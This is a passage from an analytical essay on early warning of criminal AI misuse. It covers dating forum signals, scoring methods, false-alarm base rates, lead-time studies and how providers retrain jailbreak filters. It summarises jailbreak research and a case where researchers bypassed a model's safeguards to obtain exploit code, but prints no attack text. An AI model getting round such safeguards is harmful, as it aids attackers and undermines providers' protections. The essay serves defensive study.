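A post has at least three dates: when its author wrote it, when the collector's software copied it, and when an analyst recognised what it meant. Dupont and colleagues dated each thread by when Flare first encountered it. That is close to the true date for a forum that Flare scans every day, but the error could be months or years for a forum that Flare added later. They quote one post dated September 2024, more than three months before their sample begins. This could happen if the software first came across an old thread in 2025.

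A watcher should record three dates for each post: when the author published it, when the software copied it, and when the watcher recognized the method. Only the first date shows how old the method is, but the watcher could not have acted before the second. The time between the second and third is the delay caused by the watcher's own routine. The watcher should also save a dated copy of each post, because members edit and delete posts.

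Watchers need to define what counts as a signal before they start looking. Once a method is common, a determined search will nearly always find an earlier post that seems to predict it, though nobody would have picked it out at the time. The Quint found the first successful Grok request through this kind of search in hindsight. A workable rule is to count the first post in which someone other than the method's author reports that it works. That post comes later than the first mention, but a watcher could have acted on it.

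### Scoring the method

Rogers's five attributes describe what makes an innovation attractive to users. They leave out two things that matter to criminals, the people trying to stop them and the limits on how much there is to steal. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, fill that gap by treating cybercrime as entrepreneurship. They set out six stages that decide whether a new crime grows, and live face-swapping in scam calls illustrates each of them:

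1. **Preconditions** make the crime possible. Open-source face-swapping software and cheap gaming laptops had to exist first.
2. **Barriers to entry** keep beginners out. Setting up the software takes skill, unless a seller does it.
3. **Pathways to scale** let a working trick grow into a business. Sellers rent the software out and provide support.
4. **Bottlenecks** slow that growth. A scammer still has to talk to each victim and launder the money.
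5. **Weak defenders** leave the crime unchecked. Nobody can withdraw open-source software that people have already downloaded.
6. **Saturation** sets the upper limit, when gangs compete for the same victims or the public learns to recognise the trick.

*Cybercrime gangs as tech startups*, the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that criminals cannot raise money from investors and have to fund growth out of profits. If so, a crude method that makes money right away is more likely to spread than a clever one that needs a year of development. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a demonstration in a well-equipped laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, because an old script may do the job more cheaply.

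Anderson and colleagues developed their framework from case studies of earlier crimes, and they say it may help predict which new ones will succeed. Defenders watching early communities can use it to choose good questions, but it has not been tested as a forecasting tool.

The scoring sheet below combines the six stages with Rogers's attributes. Each answer scores 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for yes. The last two columns show the scores for the criminal chatbots sold in July 2023, which faded, and the one-click undressing that DeepNude introduced in June 2019, which spread.

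| Question | Stage | Rogers's attribute | Criminal chatbots | One-click undressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the tools exist, and does the method beat what people do already? | Preconditions | Relative advantage | 1 | 2 |
| Can a beginner try it cheaply? | Barriers to entry | Complexity, trialability | 1 | 2 |
| Can people copy or automate it, and see it work for others? | Pathways to scale | Observability | 1 | 2 |
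| Does it fit users' habits without needing a scarce skill or service? | Bottlenecks | Compatibility | 0 | 2 |
| Are defenders slow, or unable to stop it? | Weak defenders | None | 1 | 1 |
| Is there room for many more users? | Saturation | None | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 12 | | | 6 | 11 |

The chatbots needed no skill to use, but they cost money, and a free jailbreak could do much the same. Buyers still needed an expert to turn the output into working malware, and many products depended on a provider that could cut them off. DeepNude was easy to try and gave its users no proceeds to launder. It loses a point because the authorities could have identified and pursued its seller.

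This result proves very little, because anyone who fills in the sheet today knows how both cases turned out. The zero for bottlenecks, for instance, relies on complaints that users could hardly have made before the products went on sale. Someone scoring the chatbots in July 2023 would have seen jailbreaks that kept working for months, headlines around the world and new sellers arriving. Scores of 2 for pathways to scale, 1 for bottlenecks and 2 for weak defenders would have raised the chatbots' total from 6 to 9, probably enough to set off an alarm.

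The total can also mislead because a high score on one question often can't make up for a low score on another. A fraud that nobody can cash out will not spread, however easy it is to try. A watcher should therefore look at the lowest score as well as the total. Neither number measures harm, and a harmless prank could score 12, so the watcher needs to judge harm separately.

A fair test would score methods whose outcome is still unknown. Two people would score each method without seeing each other's answers, lock their scores, and compare them with what had happened a year later. They would also need to keep the methods that produced signals but no later harm, so that they could count false alarms.

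### How rarity produces false alarms

The value of any score depends on how many methods spread. There is no good count for AI misuse, but security companies keep one for software flaws, many of which look dangerous when researchers publish them but never lead to an attack. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4 per cent of the number newly recorded, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. For 2025, CyberScoop reports a VulnCheck figure of 1 per cent, or 422 of more than 40,000 flaws.

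The ratio does not follow one group of flaws over time. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it is published, so some flaws published this year will join the list later. The ratio also falls when researchers find more flaws, even if attackers do just as much damage. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the discoveries to researchers using AI.

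If a watcher scores 1,000 candidate misuse methods and the 1.4 per cent rate also holds for them, 14 will spread and 986 will not. Suppose the scoring sheet is fairly good, flagging 80 per cent of the methods that will spread and only 10 per cent of those that won't. It will correctly flag about 11 methods and wrongly flag about 99, so about nine in ten alarms will be false.

The general formula, where b is the share of methods that spread, s the share of those that the watcher flags, and f the share of the others that the watcher flags by mistake, is:

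share of alarms that are right = bs/(bs + (1 − b)f)

| Share of methods that spread | Share of the others flagged by mistake | Correct alarms per 1,000 methods | False alarms per 1,000 methods | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 10% | 11 | 99 | 10% |
| 1.4% | 1% | 11 | 10 | 53% |
| 2.7% | 10% | 22 | 97 | 18% |
| 8.4% | 10% | 67 | 92 | 42% |

All four rows assume that the watcher flags 80 per cent of the methods that will spread. The 8.4 per cent in the last row is the share of jailbreak families that became large in Shen and colleagues' data, 11 of 131. It may be a better guide than the rate for software flaws, because a jailbreak family is counted only after somebody has copied the text, whereas a flaw is recorded even if no criminal is interested in it. But a jailbreak family can become large without becoming mainstream abuse, so the true figure for misuse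 methods could well be lower.

When only 1.4 per cent of methods are dangerous, catching more of them barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. If a sheet flagged all 14 dangerous methods in 1,000 but also flagged 10 per cent of the harmless ones, only 12 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Cutting those mistaken flags to 1 per cent would make more than half the alarms correct. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because someone who never raised an alarm would be right about 98.6 per cent of the methods.

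False alarms also take up staff time. If an analyst needs two working days to test each flagged method, testing 110 of them would take 220 days, about a year's work, and confirm 11 real threats. Testing the sheet itself would also be slow, because to observe ten methods that spread, a watcher would have to score about 700 at the lower rate, or 120 at the rate for jailbreak families.

### Reviewing the score

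Scoring flagged methods a second time can remove many false alarms. Suppose the watcher rescores the 110 flagged methods a month later, using new evidence and with the same error rates. About nine methods that will spread and ten that won't will remain flagged, so nearly half the alarms will be correct. But rescoring adds a month's delay, and the watcher will now have missed five of the original 14 methods that will spread. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a method misjudged once may be misjudged again for the same reason.

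Events that call for immediate review include a seller packaging the method, a provider blocking it, a respected member endorsing or dismissing it, and accounts that post about several stages of fraud carrying it from one community to another. Forum administrators can also provide a signal, as they did in March 2025 when Exploit, an elite cybercrime forum, opened an AI section at members' request. Product launches matter most. The score for undressing people in photos on X should have changed on the day in December 2025 when X let any user ask Grok to alter other people's photos.

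Reviewing methods one at a time doesn't show whether criminals as a whole are moving from experiments to routine use. To gauge that shift, Benoît Dupont suggests in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* tracking the share of products and services on criminal markets that are advertised as using AI. Sellers have little reason to hide their use of AI, he argues, because advertising it helps them compete. If the share passed certain thresholds, which he does not specify, observers could say with more confidence that the experimental phase was ending.

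The indicator is easy to measure repeatedly, but as Dupont says, it measures advertising rather than adoption. The incentive that stops sellers from hiding their use of AI also encourages them to claim it falsely, as many sellers of criminal chatbots did. Later, once every product uses AI, sellers may stop mentioning it, and the share would fall while use was still rising.

A few prolific advertisers can also distort the figure. *A Bulletproof Business* classified 1,116,071 messages from 167 criminal Telegram communities and found that about 19 per cent advertised hosting or other infrastructure. One group produced more than half of those advertisements, and without that group's messages the share would drop to roughly 10 per cent. Counting sellers instead of messages would help. So would counting only new listings, since old ones can stay up long after a product stops working.

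Even a careful count of listings should be paired with a measure of use. Dupont suggests several, including the number of scams that victims report, the number of fraudulent messages and calls that defenders intercept, and the rate at which new accounts appear on platforms that scammers use. A rise in any of these could have causes other than AI. But if AI listings multiply while all of these measures stay flat, the most likely explanation is that sellers are advertising something few people use.

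## Measuring how much warning the watching gives

A score estimates whether a method will spread, but whoever funds the monitoring of early users also needs to know how much warning it gives. Published figures range from three days to 27 months, mainly because researchers measure the time between different events. Few of these figures concern AI misuse.

### What a sound measurement needs

Researchers have to decide in advance what counts as a signal and what counts as mainstream abuse. The safest starting date comes from a log that watchers fill in as posts appear and can't change later. The end date has to be when the abuse itself reaches the mainstream threshold, because an official report may appear weeks later and make the warning look longer than it was.

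To count false alarms, researchers also need null cases, in which a method or flaw produced signals but no later harm. They need cases of harm without a prior signal just as much. If they collect only attacks that had a signal, their data will make it seem that attacks always give warning.

Forum members also read the news. Suppose a newspaper describes a new method on 10 March, forum members start discussing it on 12 March, and abuse becomes mainstream on 10 April. The forum gives a lead time of 29 days, but anyone who read the newspaper had 31. To find out what the watch adds, stop the clock at the first public news or at mainstream abuse, whichever comes earlier:

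E = min(t(news), t(mainstream)) − t(signal)

In this example E is −2 days, so watching added no warning. E was also short for face-swapped pornography, because Vice reported on it years before mass abuse began.

### AI's late arrival in two fraud communities

AI first came up in Dread's banking fraud community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in its laundering community 27 months after. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning defenders could get by watching the earlier stages of fraud.

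The estimate depends on only three mentions of AI in the banking community and five in the laundering community. When mentions are this rare, the first tends to appear late even if nothing is delaying it. If three mentions fall at random over the 38 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, the first will appear after 9.5 months on average. With five mentions, the average is 6.3 months.

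The paper doesn't test whether chance could explain the delays, but a rough calculation gives some indication. If mentions were equally likely at any time in the 38 months, the probability would be (20/38)^3, or about 0.15, that all three banking mentions came after month 18, and (11/38)^5, or about 0.002, that all five laundering mentions came after month 27. With the 35 months that the paper uses for its monthly rates, the probabilities fall to 0.11 and 0.0006.

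Chance could therefore easily explain the banking delay. The laundering delay looks much harder to explain by chance, but only if the five mentions were independent. All five were comments rather than opening posts, so several may belong to one conversation. If they all came from a single thread, there is only one date to explain, and the probability of it falling after month 27 is 11/38, or 0.29. Growing interest in AI would also make late mentions more likely. If talk of AI rose steadily from zero over the 38 months, the probabilities would be 0.47 for banking and 0.03 for laundering, even with independent mentions.

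The choice of starting point matters even more. The researchers measure the delays from a product release, not from a signal on the forum. Dread's hacking community first mentioned AI in April 2018, and counting from then would make the delays 73 and 82 months.

The measured intervals also end when discussion appears, which is not evidence of use. The researchers did not follow any particular method from one community to another, so the 18 and 27 months are not lead times for any method. A defender who planned around them could be badly unprepared.

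### Signals before attacks on critical infrastructure

The best-designed recent study examines the timing of attacks on services such as power, water and hospitals. In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) collected 54 attacks from 2010 to 2024 and 12 null cases. They then looked for earlier signals in public sources, including government alerts, databases of software flaws, security companies' research and malware collections. A signal usually counted if it involved the same flaw, malware, attacker or infrastructure as the attack.

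The study found 117 signals dated on or before the day of an attack. They came a median of 23 days before the attack, and the middle half came 6 to 59 days before. Each signal is counted separately, so an attack with five signals counts five times. An attack's lead time runs from its earliest signal, so the typical lead per attack was probably longer than 23 days.

Other choices make the result look better than it is. The collection included only attacks with at least one signal dated no later than the attack. If another 27 attacks had come with no signal, a third of all attacks would have given no warning, but the published median would still be 23 days.

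Same-day signals also counted, and made up 20 of the 117. One concerns MOVEit, a file-transfer program that criminals began exploiting on 27 May 2023. The flaw was first disclosed publicly on 31 May and entered in the main US database of software flaws on 2 June. The researchers recorded that entry as a same-day signal by using the date of the first exploitation, a convention they disclose.

The researchers also relied on hindsight when they matched signals to attacks. For the May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, they count as a signal a security company's report from 270 days earlier. It described the emergence of DarkSide, a ransomware group (one that locks or steals data and demands payment). The connection became clear only after investigators blamed DarkSide for the attack. Someone reading the report in August 2020 would have learned that a new gang existed, but not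 that a pipeline was in danger.

The study's main strength is its null cases, which are mostly serious software flaws that led to no reported disruption within 180 days. The US flaw database produced signals for 11 of the 12, so it is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Research from security companies covered 42 of the 54 attacks but also 4 of the 12 null cases. Six other types of source, including US government alerts, produced no signals for the null cases, but with only 12 cases, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

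From these counts the researchers calculate that 91 per cent of the cases flagged by security companies' research were real attacks. That figure depends on the collection having more than four attacks for every null case, and they warn that real proportions differ. If only 1.4 per cent of candidate threats led to harm, as in the earlier false-alarm calculation, about 3 per cent of the cases flagged by this research would be real attacks.

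Dark-web monitoring was the closest thing in the study to watching an early community, but it yielded fewer than three verified signals, too few to include in the comparison. The researchers bought no commercial feeds, so a company with access to closed forums might have found more. Still, nearly all the measured warning came from people who write about attackers rather than from the attackers' own discussions.

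Emeksiz and colleagues' own data don't support their conclusion that reviewing sources weekly loses about half the available warning. A signal that appears at a random time waits an average of 3.5 days for a weekly review and half a day for a daily one. Out of 23 days of warning, the weekly review therefore loses about 15 per cent and the daily review about 2 per cent. A weekly review would lose half the warning only if the warning lasted about seven days.

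The frequency of review matters when leads are short. Of the 117 signals, 32 came within a week of the attack, but 20 of those came on the same day, and a daily review would mostly miss them too. For the other 12, about one in ten of all the signals, switching from weekly to daily review could give defenders some warning instead of none. A weekly review would be much too slow for jailbreaks that stop working within days.

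The study measures the timing of publication, but not whether anyone noticed the signal or acted on it. If it took 70 days to get from first post to working defence, as in the invented example earlier, more than three-quarters of these 117 signals would have come too late.

### Leads over lists and official reports

Some researchers measure how far ahead they are of a published list rather than of an attack. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that read X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord and write reports on new threats. Over 31 days in March and April 2026, the system collected about 874,000 posts and produced 8,288 reports.

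The researchers compared TIBlender's findings with PhishTank, a public list of websites that impersonate real ones to steal passwords and other data. The two had 227 entries in common. TIBlender found 71 of them first, by an average of 72 hours.

The 72-hour figure covers only the entries where TIBlender was ahead of PhishTank. TIBlender was not ahead for the other 156 entries, more than two-thirds of the total, and the paper gives no average that includes them. If PhishTank led by 72 hours on each of those, TIBlender would be 27 hours behind on average across all the entries. Among all six lists in the comparison, TIBlender was first for 18.7 per cent of 1,126 shared entries.

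A warning can also come before an official listing but after the first attacks. The US government keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. For 8 of the 45 flaws that both covered, TIBlender's report came before the catalogue entry, by an average of 94 hours. It reported a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 1.9 days before the catalogue did. But that report drew on posts by people whose access keys had already been stolen, so it could have helped other Langflow users but came too late for the first victims.

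TIBlender's breadth may be more valuable than its speed. About 95 per cent of the 4,914 phishing-related web addresses and domains it found were missing from PhishTank. To check for mistakes, two security engineers read 1,000 of its reports, half with entries on the public lists and half without. They judged that about 2 per cent of each half described no real threat. This figure measures the reports' accuracy, not whether harm followed, so it can't be compared with a false-alarm rate based on null cases.

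The engineers also read 1,000 groups of posts that the system had discarded as unimportant and found six real threats. At that rate, the 172,683 groups discarded at this step would contain about 1,000 real threats. Nakano and colleagues put the running cost at about $37 a day, excluding staff. The system did not cover underground forums, so its results are little help in estimating how much defenders would gain by watching those.

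*STINER* (Ech-Chammakhy, Azrara and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer lead. The researchers labelled 2,100 posts from X and trained a language model to pick out the attackers, victims and stolen data mentioned in such posts. Using the model, they found a jump in posts about SafePay, a ransomware group, in the week of 12–18 May 2025. They say this was six to seven weeks before the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, identified the group as a rising threat in its second-quarter figures.

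The second quarter ended on 30 June, six to seven weeks after that jump, so the lead is only the time left in the quarter. However good the monitoring was, the lead would have been about 12 weeks for a gang that surged in the first week of April and only a few days for one that surged in late June.

The posts also gave no warning of the attacks they described, because they reported SafePay's claims to have already hit particular victims. Other organisations could have used the news to prepare, but nobody has measured how much time they had. Ech-Chammakhy and colleagues also chose SafePay because ENISA had already named it, and they don't count how many other gangs had a similar jump and then faded.

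### Early attempts to predict attacks

Researchers tried to predict attacks from online discussion years before ChatGPT. *Early Warnings of Cyber Threats in Online Discussions* (Sapienza, Shakarian and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that looked for unfamiliar words in the tweets of 69 security experts, then searched nearly 200 hacking and fraud sites for the same words. The system issued 661 alerts between September 2016 and January 2017. Five people checked the alerts, and a majority of them judged 84 per cent relevant to a current or imminent threat.

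An alert could count as relevant without being early, because the checkers could look up attacks that happened before, during or after it. When hackers exposed nearly 800,000 accounts from a pornography site, the system's first alert came a day after the press reports. The alerts also overlapped heavily. The word "mirai" alone set off 94 of them, or 14 per cent.

Mirai was malware that took over internet-connected cameras and routers, and on 21 October 2016 attackers used it to knock hundreds of popular websites offline. The system's first alert came on 5 September, from posts by security experts on Twitter. Sapienza and colleagues report a lead time of 49 days, although these dates are 46 days apart. Mirai's code did not appear on a dark-web forum until 30 September, three weeks before the attack, so someone watching only the forums would have had less than half as much warning.

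Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis*, tried to predict the days on which one company would receive malicious emails. They used patterns of replies on 53 dark-web forums, drawing only on activity at least a week old. Their best single measure caught 65% of the attacks (recall), but only 44% of its alarms were correct (precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.53, compared with 0.37 for chance (0.34 in another part of the paper).

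Beating chance is too easy a test. The company recorded malicious emails on 97 of 335 days, so predicting an attack every day would be right 29 per cent of the time and miss no attack days, which gives an F1 score of 0.45. The forum model did only slightly better than this useless forecast, although the proportion of attack days may have been different in the months the researchers used for testing. Counting the day's forum threads gave 0.50, nearly as good as the elaborate analysis of who replied to whom.

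| Study | What the researchers timed | Against what | Lead | False alarms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundriyal and colleagues | First mention of AI in two fraud communities | ChatGPT's release | Delays of 18 and 27 months | Not counted | Only three and five mentions, and talk is not use |
| Emeksiz and colleagues | Public signals | 54 attacks on infrastructure | Median 23 days, middle half 6 to 59 | 0 to 11 of 12 null cases, depending on the source | Left out attacks with no earlier or same-day signal |
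| Nakano and colleagues | Phishing sites found through social media | Entry on a public list | 72 hours on average, for 71 of 227 entries | About 2% of reports | The average ignores the other 156 entries |
| Ech-Chammakhy and colleagues | A jump in posts about one ransomware group | A quarterly official report | Six to seven weeks | Not counted | One case, and the attacks had already begun |
| Sapienza and colleagues | Alerts from experts' tweets and hacking forums | The Mirai attack | 46 days, in one case | About 16% of 661 alerts | Relevant alerts could come after an attack |
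| Sarkar and colleagues | Activity on 53 forums | Malicious emails at one company | About a week, by design | 56% of alarms | Barely beats predicting an attack every day |

### The missing measurement for AI misuse

Most of these studies measure the timing of attacks, or of traces of attacks such as web addresses, and none follows a misuse method from its first signal to mainstream abuse. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this directly for a jailbreak or an AI fraud method. In 2023, jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to reach sharing sites, but that is only part of the time a method takes to reach mainstream abuse.

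Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring lead time in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They recovered 188 archived copies, dating from February to December 2023, of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. For each of 76 jailbreaks, they found the day its votes peaked, which they treat as the moment it went viral. The time from a jailbreak's first appearance on the site to that peak would have been a rough lead time. But they were building a test for software that detects jailbreaks, so they discarded the earlier votes and treated the peak as the day the jailbreak appeared.

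Someone could still calculate the missing interval from the archived pages. A fixed number of votes would be a better threshold than the peak, because nobody can identify the peak until it has passed. Votes are only a rough measure of how much people used a jailbreak, though, and early votes probably attracted more votes because the site listed the most popular jailbreaks first.

Piet and colleagues' main result is that a jailbreak detector goes out of date within months. A detector trained on one month of data at first missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5 per cent. In a stricter test that allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests, retraining the detector every week cut the share it missed from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, without people labelling any new data. If that holds in practice, a provider may need only about a week's warning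 of jailbreaks that resemble old ones. The researchers expect this kind of retraining to fail against a completely new type of jailbreak. They also used the votes to simulate most of the jailbreak use in their data.

To measure the warning time directly, watchers would start by logging each method once a second person confirms that it works. An independent body would keep a dated copy of the log that nobody could edit. Security companies could supply posts, but their commercial interest means they shouldn't choose the threshold or decide which cases count.

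For jailbreaks, the threshold might be 1,000 accounts using the same text, or a close variant, within a week. Providers could count these in their own logs and give the independent body only the date when a jailbreak reached the threshold. As a rough check, researchers could compare the dates of forum posts with the dates of jailbreaks in public chatbot data. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among nearly 20,000 real requests from one public, dated collection. For fraud, the threshold might be 100 victims in a month. Researchers should use the date of each offence, because victims may report it much later.

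Each method would need at least a year of follow-up. Hughes and colleagues argue that criminal innovations take a long time to mature and that many fail before they grow. With a 180-day limit like the one in the infrastructure study, researchers could count a slow method as a null case too soon. Methods logged near the end of the study would not have had a full year. Dropping those that had not yet crossed the threshold would leave only the fast successes among them and make the typical lead look too short. The researchers could instead report what share of methods crossed the threshold within 30, 90 and 180 days, calculating each share only from methods they had followed for that long.

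A separate team would list, without seeing the log, every method that crossed the threshold, including those that people invented independently or that arrived with a new product. It would then check which ones the watchers had logged. Suppose 20 methods became mainstream, and the watchers had logged 12 of them, with leads of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 60 days. The median lead for the 12 is 32.5 days. If the eight misses count as zero, the median for all 20 is 12.5 days. A watch's funders should see both figures.

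The team would also record the first news story, academic paper or company report on each method, so that it could calculate E as well as the lead time. To calculate usable lead time from lead time, it would need the dates when watchers confirmed each method and when a defence went into service.

It should also measure how much harm was still to come on that last date. *Tracking What Works* (2026) shows how to do this for malware that steals passwords. In campaigns that used software as the lure, it found that 47.6 per cent of observed infections came in the first five days and 63.8 per cent in the first ten. A perfect defence could have prevented at most 52.4 per cent of them if it started after day five, and at most 36.2 per cent if it started after day ten. Campaigns aimed at gamers developed more slowly, so a defence that started after day ten could still have prevented up to 46.8 per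 cent. A figure like this is more useful to a funder than a number of days, because it shows how much harm the delay allows.

The main obstacle is the number of methods needed. If ten methods became mainstream, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median lead would run from about the second-shortest lead to the second-longest, which could easily be from a week to a year. With 30, it would run from the tenth-shortest to the tenth-longest. To get those 30, watchers would have to log about 360 methods at the rate for jailbreak families, or more than 2,100 at the rate for software flaws. Few organisations could do that alone, so several would have to use the same rules and pool their logs.

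Replaying old data would be quicker. The archive that Hughes and colleagues used contains more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. Researchers could show analysts only the posts up to a certain date, ask which methods would spread, and then check the answers against what happened. The analysts would need to be unaware of the outcome. A language model would be a poor substitute because its training data may include later news about the same methods, so it could appear to predict outcomes that were already in that data.

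## Using a warning before the method is common

Defenders can respond to a warning by closing accounts, updating filters, warning the public, changing the checks on a platform or at a bank, calling in the police, or changing the law. These responses take anywhere from hours to years, so a warning may leave plenty of time for some of them but come too late for others.

### How long each defence takes

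A provider can cut off access almost at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Finding the right account to close takes much longer. In a case Anthropic described in September 2026, criminals stole a customer's API key (a code that lets software use a model at the owner's expense) and carried out attacks with it for about three weeks. Their activity looked like the customer's to the provider.

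Filters, also called classifiers, take longer. They are separate AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that a filter can often be adjusted in 1 to 10 days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to fix. For Fable 5, Anthropic announced an improved filter 18 days after the government's order. It was reviewing evidence with officials for some of that time, and it doesn't say how long the training took.

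Public warnings can come quickly. In the MOVEit attacks of 2023, the software flaw became public four days after criminals began exploiting it. Platforms can also act within days when they are under pressure. X first restricted Grok's image requests eight days after the surge began and tightened the rules six days later. Comparable dates for banks' identity checks are hard to find, and a bank that has not yet lost money may well be slower than X was during a scandal.

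Police work usually takes much longer, because investigators have to identify people and gather evidence. London's Metropolitan Police began investigating LabHost, a service that sold ready-made phishing sites, in June 2022 and took it down about 22 months later, in April 2024. The EU's ban on nudification tools took 378 days from the bill's proposal to the day it applied, not counting the years before the proposal.

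The table applies these times to a short warning of 23 days and a long one of 18 months (548 days). Both are examples, not measured lead times for a misuse method. The calculation allows ten days to notice and check the signal.

| Defence | Time to put in place | Usable lead time from 23 days | Usable lead time from 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing known accounts | 1 day or less | 12 days | 537 days |
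| Adjusting a filter | 1 to 10 days | 3 to 12 days | 528 to 537 days |
| New filter, as for Fable 5 | 18 days | −5 days | 520 days |
| Public warning | 4 days | 9 days | 534 days |
| Changing a platform's rules | 8 to 14 days | −1 to 5 days | 524 to 530 days |
| Police takedown | About 670 days | −657 days | −132 days |
| New law | 378 days | −365 days | 160 days |

Most rows are based on a single case, and the times are counted from different starting points. The MOVEit figure, for instance, includes the time before anyone noticed the attacks. But the gap between the fast and slow defences is so wide that better figures probably wouldn't eliminate it.

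With a 23-day warning, how fast the watchers work matters as much as how fast the defence can be put in place. If they took 25 days to notice and check the signal, as in the first invented example, every figure in the third column would be negative. With an 18-month warning, the same delay would make almost no difference, and the result would depend on whether anyone had used the time to start the slow work.

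### Turning a few examples into a filter

Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months behind the newest jailbreaks. A provider can retrain a separate filter far more often. But the provider may have only one or two examples of a new jailbreak, and a filter trained on those alone might learn to block only their exact wording.

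Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a way round this problem, which they call jailbreak proliferation:

1. The provider collects at least one confirmed example of the new jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises how the example works, then writes many variations on it aimed at different harmful requests.
3. The provider mixes these with harmless requests, so that the filter learns to tell the two apart.
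4. It trains the filter on the mixture.
5. It sets the filter's threshold so that it blocks no larger a share of ordinary requests than before.

The researchers tried five defences on three models, using six kinds of jailbreak and up to 1,000 generated variations of each kind. Retraining the filter worked best. Given one example of each kind, the retrained filter cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by 99.6 per cent and that of unseen altered versions by 93.6 per cent. Much of this reduction came from the generated variations, the full set of which lowered the average success rate across both groups from 12 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. A simpler defence, which searched for telltale text patterns, did nearly as well on similar jailbreaks but much worse on altered ones.

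The tests favored the method in two ways. The researchers chose the altered versions beforehand, whereas real users would keep adjusting a jailbreak until it got past the new filter. The filter was also trained on harmless requests from the same public collection that the researchers later used to count mistaken refusals. They acknowledge that this may partly explain why mistaken refusals hardly rose.

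They also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. The first example may come from a forum post or from the provider's own traffic. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that takes a suspicious request, separates the possible jailbreak from the question attached to it, and tries the jailbreak on other questions that a model should refuse. If the model answers them, the jailbreak is real. When both wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless requests, the monitor missed 4.1 per cent of successful jailbreaks and their weekly retrained filter missed 0.2 per cent. But the monitor caught some unfamiliar types that the filter missed, so it is better suited to alerting analysts than to blocking users.

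Anthropic tried proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier filter. It divided the prompts by date, trained on the older half and tested on the newer half. The success rate of the newer prompts fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Splitting by date is a fairer test than splitting at random, because a real filter also has to block jailbreaks that come later. However, the newer prompts were not written in response to the retrained filter.

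Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Faster training would therefore save a provider very little time. Anyone trying to shorten the response should look at how the provider confirms a jailbreak and approves a change.

Tightening a filter also risks blocking legitimate users. In the same test, the share of harmless questions blocked in one set of advanced biology problems rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early version of the company's filters increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 per cent. It also describes a replacement with a much lower refusal rate.

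### What providers did in 2026

The best-documented recent case involves Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government acted after learning of their report. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the truce that followed as fragile.

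Anthropic says the improved filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the filter would block a reworked version. The company also accepted that the filter would interrupt more ordinary coding. Its biology filters had a similar problem, and it narrowed them in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. A provider can therefore block broadly at first and narrow the filter later, but until then the filter will interrupt some users' legitimate work.

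Providers now also pay or invite outsiders to find jailbreaks before attackers do. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that worked across a whole field of dangerous questions, and paid security companies to watch public forums and black markets for other jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 dispute, it opened a reporting scheme for cybersecurity jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. This addresses part of the complaint that outsiders had nowhere to report. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into one that worked broadly. The company then used this work to improve its defences.

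Research is moving towards filters that update continuously. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that adds newly observed prompts to its store of examples, and its detection of the more adaptable jailbreaks improved as it added them. The paper also reports that even jailbreaks with very different wording often share a recognisable strategy. If this remains true, a few early examples will still be useful after users start rewriting them.

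In 2025 Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak for its most dangerous category, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The forecast assumed that an attacker would need help over weeks or months. According to Peng and colleagues, rapid response works well when each failure does little damage, but badly when one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

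### Forums compared with providers' records

A provider's records show what people did with its model, and forum posts seldom do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The company seldom states which source came first in a given case, so outsiders can only partly work out who noticed what.

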